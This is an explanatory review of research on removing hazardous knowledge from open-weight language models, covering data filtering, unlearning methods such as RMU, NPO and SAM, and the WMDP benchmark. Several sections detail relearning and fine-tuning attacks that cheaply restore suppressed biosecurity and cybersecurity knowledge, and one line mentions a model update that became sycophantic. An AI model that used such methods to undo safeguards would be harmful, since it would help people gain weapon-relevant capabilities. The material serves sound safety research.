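# Removing capabilities from open-weight models: does the removal survive fine-tuning and distillation?

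## What it means to remove a capability from an open-weight model

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI have released large language models this way. These models learn from a large share of the public internet, including subjects such as virology, chemistry and computer security, and some of what they learn could help someone build a weapon.

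Capability removal is any method that aims to leave a model without a chosen body of knowledge or skill while keeping the rest. A developer can try to do this before training, by leaving documents on the topic out of the training data (data filtering), or afterwards, by further training meant to undo what the model has learned about the topic (unlearning). Either way, the developer has to ask whether the capability will stay absent after the weights are released and other people can retrain the model.

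### Why published weights change the problem

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers has defences that do not depend on what the model knows. It can screen prompts and answers with separate classifiers, monitor accounts for misuse and close suspicious ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that little of this carries over to open-weight models. A developer can ship a content filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch the filter off, and nobody can monitor use centrally.

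Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic and liable to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

The most important difference is that anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. At each step, the training program measures the model's error on a batch of examples (the loss) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make this difficult.

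Removal is therefore a matter of degree, and it only needs to withstand people who could not train a comparable model from scratch, since anyone who could has no need of the release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, uses the same limit. It assumes an attacker who has technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but cannot build a model of that class from scratch.

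### Forget sets, retain sets and oracles

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the unwanted capability. The developer assembles a forget set of examples of what the model should lose and a retain set of examples of what it should keep. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used biology papers as the forget set and general encyclopedia text as the retain set. They had also collected harmless biology text as a possible retain set, but the method worked better when the two sets were clearly different, because training on text close to the forbidden topic can teach the model that topic again.

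Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, or as its internal activations on those texts move away from their original values. L_retain is low when the model does well on the retain set, or stays close to its original behaviour there. The number α sets the trade-off between the two, and a larger α protects general ability more but leaves more of the unwanted capability in place. Unlearning methods differ mainly in what they use for L_forget. The simplest choice is the ordinary prediction loss with its sign reversed.

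The forget and retain sets are only samples of a topic. In privacy work, where unlearning began, the forget set contains exactly the records to erase, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. A developer worried about weapons instead wants to remove a model's knowledge of an entire field using a limited number of texts, so the unlearning must also remove facts that don't appear in the forget set. Li and colleagues therefore assumed that the unlearning method would have no access to the final test questions.

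The usual standard for complete removal is an oracle model, which researchers train from scratch on the same data but without anything directly related to the topic. This is feasible in small experiments. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and an oracle of the same design on only the English text. Building an oracle for a large commercial model would require finding every relevant document, then paying for the main training run a second time. Fine-tuning can still teach the oracle Korean, but only as quickly as a model can learn it for the first time.

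### Distillation and its loss

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A language model's output at each point in a text is a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Ordinary training compares those probabilities with the one token that really did come next. Distillation compares them with the teacher's whole list, usually through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

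D(p‖q) = Σ p_i · ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the teacher's probability for token i, q_i is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of just three tokens and the text "The capital of Australia is":

| Next token | Teacher p | Student q | p · ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.2355 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.0811 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.0693 |
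| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0851 |

An untrained student that gave each token a probability of one third would have a loss of about 0.297, and a perfect copy of the teacher would have a loss of zero. Training changes the student's raw score for each token in proportion to p − q. For the student in this example, that raises Canberra's score by 0.2 units and lowers the other two by 0.1 each. The student also learns that the teacher gives Sydney a higher probability than Melbourne, which it could not learn from the correct answer alone, and a good deal of information passes from teacher to student through small differences like this.

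A student that starts from random weights can learn only from the teacher's outputs and the texts on which the two are compared. This makes distillation appealing for capability removal, because if an unlearned teacher no longer displays the capability, the student may have nothing to copy it from. The training run is long, however, since the student has to learn everything else as well.

### WMDP, MMLU and the 25% target

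Most experiments on hazardous knowledge use one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It consists of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, 3,668 of them in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They deliberately left out sensitive material and asked instead about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, its components and closely related topics. To check that scores on the proxy reflected hazardous knowledge itself, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public biosecurity questions, both before and after unlearning.

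Researchers use MMLU, a broader multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge, to check what the model has kept. Both tests offer four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues' smaller model, Zephyr-7B, began at 65.5% on the biosecurity questions and 58.5% on MMLU. Ideal removal would lower the biosecurity score to about 25% and leave the MMLU score unchanged. A WMDP score far below 25% would suggest that the knowledge remains, because a model can avoid the right answers that consistently only if it can still distinguish them from the wrong ones.

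Li and colleagues take a low score as evidence that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. Some of the biosecurity questions can also be guessed from the wording of the options, so a model may score 30% on the full set, above the 25% expected from random guessing, without any knowledge of pathogens. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a study of data filtering, therefore reports results on a harder subset of 868 questions that resist such shortcuts, and on a version of the test in which the model has to favour the right answer without choosing from a lettered list.

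### Suppression, removal and the cost of relearning

A WMDP score of 25% measures only a model's current behaviour, so we can't use it to distinguish removal from suppression, a change that stops the model showing a capability but leaves weights that can relearn it quickly. Many different settings of the weights (parameterisations) produce the same outputs, and some of them need only a short training run to recover the old capability. Lee and colleagues trained a model until its outputs matched an oracle's almost exactly, and it still relearned the missing material much faster than the oracle did.

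Researchers test whether a capability was removed or only suppressed by trying to bring it back. In a relearning attack, they fine-tune the model to recover the capability, and a relearning curve plots the recovered score against the length of the attack. If the capability was only suppressed, the curve starts near chance and climbs steeply. If the removal was thorough, the curve should run close to the oracle's. The curve is hard to interpret without an oracle for comparison, because any attack also trains the model, so a rising score may reflect new learning rather than recovery.

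The outcome depends heavily on the attacker's settings, especially the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. A rate that is too low barely changes the model, and one that is too high ruins it. The best rate differs between models, so a defence can look strong only because the tester chose a bad rate. Lee and colleagues run each attack at several learning rates and keep the highest forget score reached. Defences should be judged by that score, since a real attacker can also try more than once.

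Tamper resistance is the amount of data, compute or training an attack needs to succeed. Researchers measure it in several units that do not convert neatly. A step, for example, is one update of the weights, but it may process a handful of examples or thousands. In their longest attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The models were originally trained on 550 billion tokens, so the attack used roughly 1/1,800 as many tokens and about the same fraction of the compute.

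Reports of how much fine-tuning a defence can withstand are hard to compare because some count training examples and others count steps. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Inventors of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, whereas tests by other teams put the best resistance at around several hundred steps. Some of that gap comes from the units, since 300 steps at 16 examples a step is 4,800 examples. The rest arises because attacks tend to be more effective when the attacker did not design the defence.

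Removal looks weakest when measured by how much money an attacker needs to undo it. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run several thousand more for very little money. They hope instead that data will be the obstacle, because good training text on a dangerous subject takes expertise to assemble and, they suggest, could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. They add that nobody has yet worked out how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to how well it works.

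### What developers and institutes claim

Developers have mostly justified open releases on grounds other than removal. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that this "did not lead to easy wins", and OpenAI based its case for release on what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own fine-tuned versions stayed below the company's "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help towards a known threat. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level.

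Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026) uses similar reasoning for the company's Inkling models. The company ran internal tests, gave four outside organisations early access and carried out a worst-case fine-tuning study, then concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. It calls removing dangerous knowledge through data curation or later training "an active research question rather than an established solution". An argument based on existing models works only for a developer that is not ahead of the others, and Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that Inkling is not at the frontier.

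Researchers who work on removal make bolder claims. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), Stephen Casper said that a model with the knowledge filtered out from the start had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That goes further than the study he was describing, in which he and his co-authors say that 10,000 training steps is not very much in absolute terms.

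Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes work with AE Studio that confines knowledge of each hazardous subject to its own removable set of neurons. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a set resisted relearning about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data did. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any of its production models. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute ranks stringent filtering among the most promising safeguards so far and notes that developers have cited it to justify publishing weights. But in its own tests on protein models, the institute found filtering "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

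The policy debate over open weights is moving faster than this evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic denied ever having sought a ban on open-weight models and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Meta, backed an open letter in favour of open weights, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Developers disclose little about their safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found that six mentioned curating data for safety. Only the gpt-oss documentation described a test of hostile fine-tuning, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance, though developers may do more than they document.

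Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems, ten of which concern tampering or the data and training meant to withstand it. Filtering training data seems to work better for removing whole scientific fields than for removing habits such as toxicity, and nobody knows how well it can work where attack and defence require the same skills, as in hacking. A filtered model might also work out a dangerous capability from harmless texts, or get the missing facts from a document that its user supplies. Studies of attacks have concentrated on fine-tuning, and few have tested pruning a model, merging it with another or distilling it against defences built to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether training a model after it has learned some kinds of knowledge can ever remove them deeply, or whether a fundamental limit prevents this.

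## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and how quickly fine-tuning restored it

Li and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark together with an unlearning method that brought models close to chance on the hazardous questions, with little loss in their general scores. Other researchers soon tried to undo the unlearning. Several used the same benchmark and the same model, Zephyr-7B, so their results are fairly easy to compare.

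### Four unlearning methods

Gradient difference (GradDiff) uses the simplest forget loss, the prediction loss with its sign reversed, and adds the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set:

L_GradDiff = −L_pred(forget) + α · L_pred(retain)

With α = 0, the method becomes plain gradient ascent, which is meant to reverse the model's training on the material by increasing the loss. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue that gradient ascent instead moves the weights along a new path and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

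Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. Suppose the developer wants the model in the earlier example, which gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.70 as the capital of Australia, to forget this fact. If q is the current probability, each step lowers Canberra's raw score in proportion to 1 − q. This factor starts at 0.30 and approaches 1 as q approaches zero, so the updates are largest for facts the model has already stopped giving. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that gradient ascent on its own soon wrecked a model's general ability and left it producing gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

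Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected answers, which here are the texts in the forget set:

L_NPO = (2/β) · E[ln(1 + r^β)], where r = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

The ratio r is the current model's probability of answer y after prompt x, divided by the original model's. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely, so training makes smaller updates for facts the model no longer gives. The setting β controls how quickly the factor shrinks, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

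Maximum entropy unlearning (MaxEnt) gives the model a definite target. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, and it is highest when every token is equally likely. MaxEnt therefore trains the model to guess at random on the forget set. One way to do this is to use the distillation loss with a "teacher" that gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V:

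L_MaxEnt = Σ (1/V) · ln((1/V) / q_i)

The table shows how the forget part of each loss would change Canberra's raw score in a vocabulary of three tokens, before the change is multiplied by the learning rate.

| Current probability of "Canberra" | GradDiff | NPO (β = 1) | MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.37 |
| 0.07 | −0.93 | −0.17 | +0.26 |
| 0.007 | −0.99 | −0.02 | +0.33 |

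MaxEnt raises the score again once the probability falls below one third, because a model that carefully avoids the right answer is not guessing.

All three of these losses depend only on the model's outputs on the forget set. Training can satisfy them by changing whichever weights are easiest to change, and nothing in the formulas requires it to erase the stored fact. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues settled on, works on the inside of the model instead. As a language model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activation. RMU picks one layer and a fixed random direction u, and trains with two losses:

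L_forget = E[(1/n) Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²]

L_retain = E[(1/n) Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²]

Here h(t) is the current activation for token t, h₀(t) is the original model's activation, n is the number of tokens in the text, and c sets the length of the target vector. On hazardous text, every token's activation moves towards the same large, meaningless vector, which the later layers process poorly. On harmless text, activations stay near their original values. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues dropped that idea when they found that the effect came from the size of the activations and that a random direction worked just as well.

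For Zephyr-7B, RMU applied the loss at layer 7 and changed weights only in layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32, so any hazardous facts stored in the other 29 layers stayed unchanged. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of the method's effect to filling the activations with junk. Removing the junk made the model coherent on hazardous topics again and recovered a good part of its knowledge. The rest of the knowledge remained inaccessible, so RMU also does something deeper.

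Judged by test scores, RMU worked well. It cut Zephyr-7B's biosecurity score from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, while MMLU fell by one point, to 57.1%. The unmodified model's scores differ by a point or two between studies and between versions of the benchmark. The three older methods that Li and colleagues tried all left the biosecurity score at 43% or higher and lowered MMLU more. RMU was less precise than the MMLU average suggests. On a larger model, Yi-34B, it cut MMLU's virology score from 57.2% to 22.3% and its computer security score from 84% to 46%.

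Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. The probes did barely better than chance. But probes can detect only what appears in the activations, and the weights can store a fact that doesn't appear there. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned an unlearned version of Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B, on the cybersecurity forget set, and its score recovered. They designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and can apply unlearning just before deploying a model, and acknowledged that it did not address relearning in open-weight models.

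The forget set covers the same subject as the test, so this experiment could not show whether the model had recovered the knowledge or learned it from scratch.

### The held-out-facts test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates relearning from new learning. They collect unrelated facts, unlearn all of them, fine-tune the model on some (T), and test it on the rest (V). If knowing T doesn't help with V, a model that answers V correctly after training on T must have kept those answers in its weights through unlearning.

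Behind the test is a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948. If removal was complete, the weights would have come out the same had the answer been 1949, apart from random variation in training. Deeb and Roger write this as

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, Y for the answer, and I for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so accuracy on V serves as an estimate. High accuracy means that the weights must still hold the information, while accuracy near chance suggests only that they probably don't.

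Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B with GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They used the dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little in common, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and a set of invented birthdays. In each case they fine-tuned on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. They chose unlearning strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

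On all three sets of real facts, the unlearned model recovered to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because random guessing gives 25% accuracy. If the original model had scored 70%, for example, 88% of that would be 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from chance to the original score.

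Stronger unlearning did little to prevent fine-tuning from restoring the knowledge. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, leaving the model useless. Fine-tuning still brought its score on the held-out event dates back up to a high level.

The test works only if T gives no help with V. Fine-tuning might supply clues about the held-out facts, or just make the model better at multiple-choice questions. To check this, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays and fine-tuned it on four-fifths of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the remaining fifth. The gap from the 25% expected by guessing is small enough to be luck, since they kept the best result from many training settings and estimated a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The check is weaker support for the WMDP result because biosecurity questions, unlike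 the invented birthdays, are not independent by construction. The argument for that result depends on how well Deeb and Roger removed questions that share information.

They also confirmed that the test can detect knowledge that is still in the weights. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and unlearned by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, but the facts had to still be in the weights because the first half hadn't changed. Fine-tuning quickly brought accuracy back to 83%.

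Recovering held-out facts is thus strong evidence of suppression, although some of the facts that failed to return may be gone. Failure to recover them would be harder to interpret. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might uncover T and leave V hidden. The test also cannot cover a skill such as programming, which does not divide into independent facts.

One result in favour of unlearning came from the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. With GradDiff or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate stayed below 35%, not far above guessing, but with RMU it was high again. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than the original training does, which makes them easier to erase. This is limited evidence from one dataset, but it is a reason to be wary of TOFU,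 a popular benchmark in which researchers teach a model about 200 invented authors and then unlearn some of them. Much of the case for NPO comes from TOFU, where Zhang and colleagues reported that it was the first method to forget half of the data with reasonable results, while earlier ones struggled with a tenth. Hazardous knowledge in a released model comes mostly from its original training, so results on TOFU may not carry over.

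### Relearning from ten examples and from public text

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, restored unlearned knowledge with far less data than the hundreds of facts from the forbidden subject that Deeb and Roger gave the attacker. They tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B released by Li and colleagues and a second copy that they had unlearned themselves with NPO. Before fine-tuning, both scored about 30% on the biosecurity questions, against 64.4% for the original model. After fine-tuning on just ten examples from the retain set, the RMU model scored 61.6% and the NPO model 52.7%, and neither lost as much as two points on MMLU. With 1,000 examples, both recovered completely.

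Ten harmless texts cannot contain the answers to hundreds of biosecurity questions, so the models must have kept that knowledge after unlearning. Łucki and colleagues describe the texts as unrelated to the hazardous knowledge. This is slightly overstated, because the retain set includes general biology and shares much of its vocabulary with the forget set, but shared vocabulary doesn't supply the missing facts. NPO resisted fine-tuning better than RMU, but it had already lowered the model's MMLU score to 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU, so some of its apparent resistance may just reflect a weaker model.

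On a multiple-choice test, a model can recognise an answer that it could not have produced unaided. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models write their own answers instead. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on general, publicly available information loosely connected to 15 of the WMDP questions, and made sure that this text did not directly answer any question in the test. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to 70 questions on a scale that runs to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Unlearning with GradDiff lowered the average to 1.09, and fine-tuning raised it to 5.20. With NPO, another unlearning method, the average rose from 1.00 to 5.08 after fine-tuning.

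These grades are weaker evidence than accuracy on held-out facts. The unlearned models sometimes answered in gibberish, and GPT-4 graded readable answers higher even when their facts were poor. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by searching for exact names. They used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget TOFU's invented authors, then fine-tuned it on some of the forgotten material, leaving out every mention of one book by each author. After light unlearning, the model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time. Longer unlearning made the titles harder to recover, which fits Deeb and Roger's finding that gradient-based methods can do real damage to facts learned by fine-tuning.

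### Retests in 2026 and a method for reapplying unlearning

RMU has done little better on a newer model. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the held-out-facts test on Llama-3.1-8B, using RMU as a baseline for their own method. RMU lowered the model's cybersecurity score from 57.6% to 28.7%, and fine-tuning on other questions brought it back to 54.6%, reversing about 90% of the fall. The biosecurity score fell from 64.0% to 26.7% and then rose to 49.8%, reversing 62% of the fall. This smaller recovery is weak evidence that RMU removed more of the biosecurity knowledge, because the model's MMLU score also fell, from 65.1% to 45.5%. A model damaged that badly would probably do worse on any test, whatever it still knew about biology.

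Shankar and colleagues surveyed gradient-based work through mid-2026 and conclude that no family of methods they reviewed produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They add that current benchmarks measure suppression well but cannot certify removal.

In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) present K-FADE, a method that aims to suppress hazardous answers while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. They do not claim that it removes knowledge from the weights. GradDiff and NPO, when combined with a retain loss, estimate their side effects at each step from a small batch of texts. K-FADE first works out how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights across the whole retain set, then uses this to set the direction in which it changes the weights.

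For a small change δ in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the retain set is roughly

½ · δᵀGδ

where the matrix G, called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, records how strongly those outputs respond to changes in each weight and each pair of weights. If g is the gradient of the forget loss, the same change raises that loss by about g·δ. The direction that achieves the most forgetting for a given disturbance to the retain set is then

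δ ∝ G⁻¹g

In a hypothetical model with only two weights, both affect the forget loss equally, so g = (1, 1), but the retain set is 100 times as sensitive to the first, so G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. To raise the forget loss by one unit, a plain gradient step moves each weight by 0.5 and causes a disturbance of about 12.6. The Gauss-Newton step raises it by the same amount by moving the first weight by about 0.01 and the second by about 0.99, which causes a disturbance of only about 0.5.

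G has a row and a column for every weight, so for a 7-billion-parameter model it has about 49 quintillion entries. McKinney and colleagues approximate it layer by layer with pairs of much smaller matrices, a technique called Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC).

Eight such steps lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity score from 64.3% to 30.1%, about the same score as RMU produced, and left MMLU at 57.2%. On 30,000 everyday instructions, K-FADE changed the model's outputs less than RMU did, with an average KL divergence from the original model of 0.029 per token, against 0.053 for RMU. However, K-FADE still turned some harmless answers about virology and genetics into gibberish.

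Fine-tuning for 200 steps, with eight examples per step, restored nearly all of the biosecurity score. K-FADE resisted fine-tuning on general encyclopedia articles better than RMU did, but it did not hold up against fine-tuning on biology papers, including harmless ones. McKinney and colleagues say that the method is not an effective defence for open-weight models.

What they offer instead is a cheap way to unlearn again. The K-FADE update is the difference between the weights after unlearning and the weights before it, so anyone who has saved that difference can add it to a model that has since gone through more training:

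θ_new = θ_fine-tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_base)

In tests, adding the unlearning update back to the fine-tuned models lowered their biosecurity score again without further training, even when the models had been fine-tuned directly on part of the forget set. This worked considerably better with K-FADE's update than with RMU's.

This is useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an online service. Customers supply the training data, but the company runs the training and holds the resulting weights, so it can add the update to every fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. However, the fine-tuning in these tests was not designed to survive the update, and a customer who knew about it might look for training data whose effects would survive it.

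Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model controls all of those stages and can stop as soon as the capability returns. The developer may still have the update, but cannot add it to the retrained model without access to that model. Publishing the update with the weights would make things worse, since anyone could subtract it from the unlearned model to recover the original. Any resistance an open-weight model has must therefore already be in the weights when the developer publishes them.

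## Unlearning with sharpness-aware minimisation

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, tried to build that resistance into the weights during unlearning. At each step, their training program estimates which small change to the weights would bring the unwanted knowledge back fastest, then trains the model so that the knowledge stays suppressed even after that change. The idea comes from adversarial training, in which developers train an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it, but here the program alters the weights. The technique, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), dates from 2021 and was originally designed to help ordinary models perform better on new data.

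### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary unlearning minimises L_forget + α · L_retain at a single setting of the weights, θ. Fan and colleagues replace the forget loss with the highest value it takes anywhere within a distance ρ of θ:

min_θ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} L_forget(θ + δ) + α · L_retain(θ) ]

Here δ lists the change to each weight, and ‖δ‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the forget set, so an attacker wants to raise it. The inner maximum represents an attacker who can move the weights by at most ρ, and the outer minimum represents the developer's training.

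Searching for the true maximum among billions of weights is impractical. For a small enough change, though, the loss follows a straight line:

L_forget(θ + δ) ≈ L_forget(θ) + g·δ

where g is the gradient of the forget loss. The product g·δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as g and is as long as the limit allows, so the worst change is

δ* = ρ · g / ‖g‖

Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. If ρ is 0.01, the worst change is (0.006, 0.008), and it raises the forget loss by about 3 × 0.006 + 4 × 0.008 = 0.05. This equals ρ times the length of the gradient, as it always does, so the developer is in effect minimising

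L_SAM(θ) ≈ L_forget(θ) + ρ‖g‖

The second term penalises weights at which the forget loss is steep, even if the loss itself is low.

In practice, the program computes g, moves the weights temporarily to θ + δ*, and computes the gradient of the forget loss again. It then returns to θ and updates the weights using this second gradient, plus α times the ordinary retain gradient. The second gradient is approximately

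∇L_forget(θ + δ*) ≈ g + ρHv, where v = g / ‖g‖

The Hessian matrix H holds the second derivatives of the forget loss, so Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v. The extra term, ρHv, is also the gradient of the penalty ρ‖g‖. SAM can therefore penalise curvature without calculating H, which would be far too large, but it needs one more gradient calculation on the forget set at each step.

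Fan and colleagues' formula implies that ρHv balances the other gradients when training settles, which is weaker than their claim that training this way drives Hv towards zero. The term also describes the curvature only along v, which is one direction out of billions.

### Sharp and flat valleys

A simple example shows why curvature should matter to an attacker. Imagine that only one weight affects the forget loss, and that unlearning has brought it to the bottom of a valley. If x is the weight's distance from the bottom and k is the curvature, the forget loss rises by

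L(x) = ½kx²

The table compares a flat valley, with k = 1, and a sharp one, with k = 100.

| Distance moved | Rise in forget loss, flat valley | Rise in forget loss, sharp valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 |

At the bottom of their valleys, the two models have the same forget loss, so testing their current behaviour would not distinguish them. From there, the same change to the weight raises the loss 100 times as much in the sharp valley as in the flat one. To raise the loss by 0.5, the attacker must move the weight by 0.1 in the sharp valley and by 1 in the flat one, so dividing the curvature by 100 forces the attacker to move the weight only 10 times as far.

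The example also shows how SAM avoids sharp valleys. Ordinary training would settle near the bottom of either valley, where the gradient is almost zero. SAM instead uses the gradient measured a distance ρ up the slope. With ρ at 0.01, that gradient is 0.01 in the flat valley and 1 in the sharp one, so SAM keeps pushing the weight around in the sharp valley but lets it almost come to rest in the flat one.

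To see whether real models behave this way, Fan and colleagues plotted the prediction loss on the forget set while moving a model's weights in two random directions. The loss surface around a model unlearned with NPO was sharp, and SAM made it much smoother. On the retain set, the surfaces looked much the same with and without SAM. Relearning attacks are a better test, because an attacker does not move the weights in random directions.

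### Results on the biosecurity questions

Fan and colleagues unlearned biosecurity from Zephyr-7B, then attacked the model by fine-tuning it for one pass over 20, 40 or 60 texts from the forget set. They report "unlearning effectiveness", which is one minus the model's accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions. After fine-tuning on 20, 40 and 60 texts, it was 0.57, 0.39 and 0.37 for NPO, and 0.70, 0.50 and 0.45 for NPO with SAM. The table gives these results as accuracies, along with those for GradDiff and RMU. The scores after an attack are averages over five random selections of texts.

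| Method | MMLU | WMDP before attack | 20 texts | 40 texts | 60 texts | 20 texts, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO + SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| GradDiff | 43% | 27% | 55% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| GradDiff + SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 55% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU + SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% | 59% |

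The original Zephyr-7B scores about 64% on these questions. Fine-tuning on 20 texts restored nearly half of the accuracy removed by ordinary NPO, but only about a tenth of that removed by NPO with SAM. With 60 texts, it restored 97% and 76% of the lost accuracy, respectively. The model unlearned using NPO with SAM scored 55% after fine-tuning on 60 texts. If the score for ordinary NPO rose evenly between 20 and 40 texts, it reached 55% at about 33. By that estimate, an attacker needed nearly twice as much data when SAM was used.

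SAM helped more when the attacker reused the same texts. Three passes through 20 texts involve as much training as one pass through 60, and the model unlearned with ordinary NPO reached 63% either way. With SAM, it reached 41% with 20 texts and 55% with 60. The variety of the data therefore mattered more than the amount of training. This gives some support to O'Brien and colleagues' hope that data will be an attacker's main obstacle, although finding 40 more texts is a very small obstacle.

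Fan and colleagues' attack, which used 20 texts on biosecurity itself, was also fairly mild. Łucki and colleagues had restored more of their own NPO model's score with just ten texts from the retain set. Fan and colleagues also tried unrelated material, with 60 examples each of news articles, school mathematics problems and film reviews. NPO with SAM kept more of its unlearning than ordinary NPO in all three cases.

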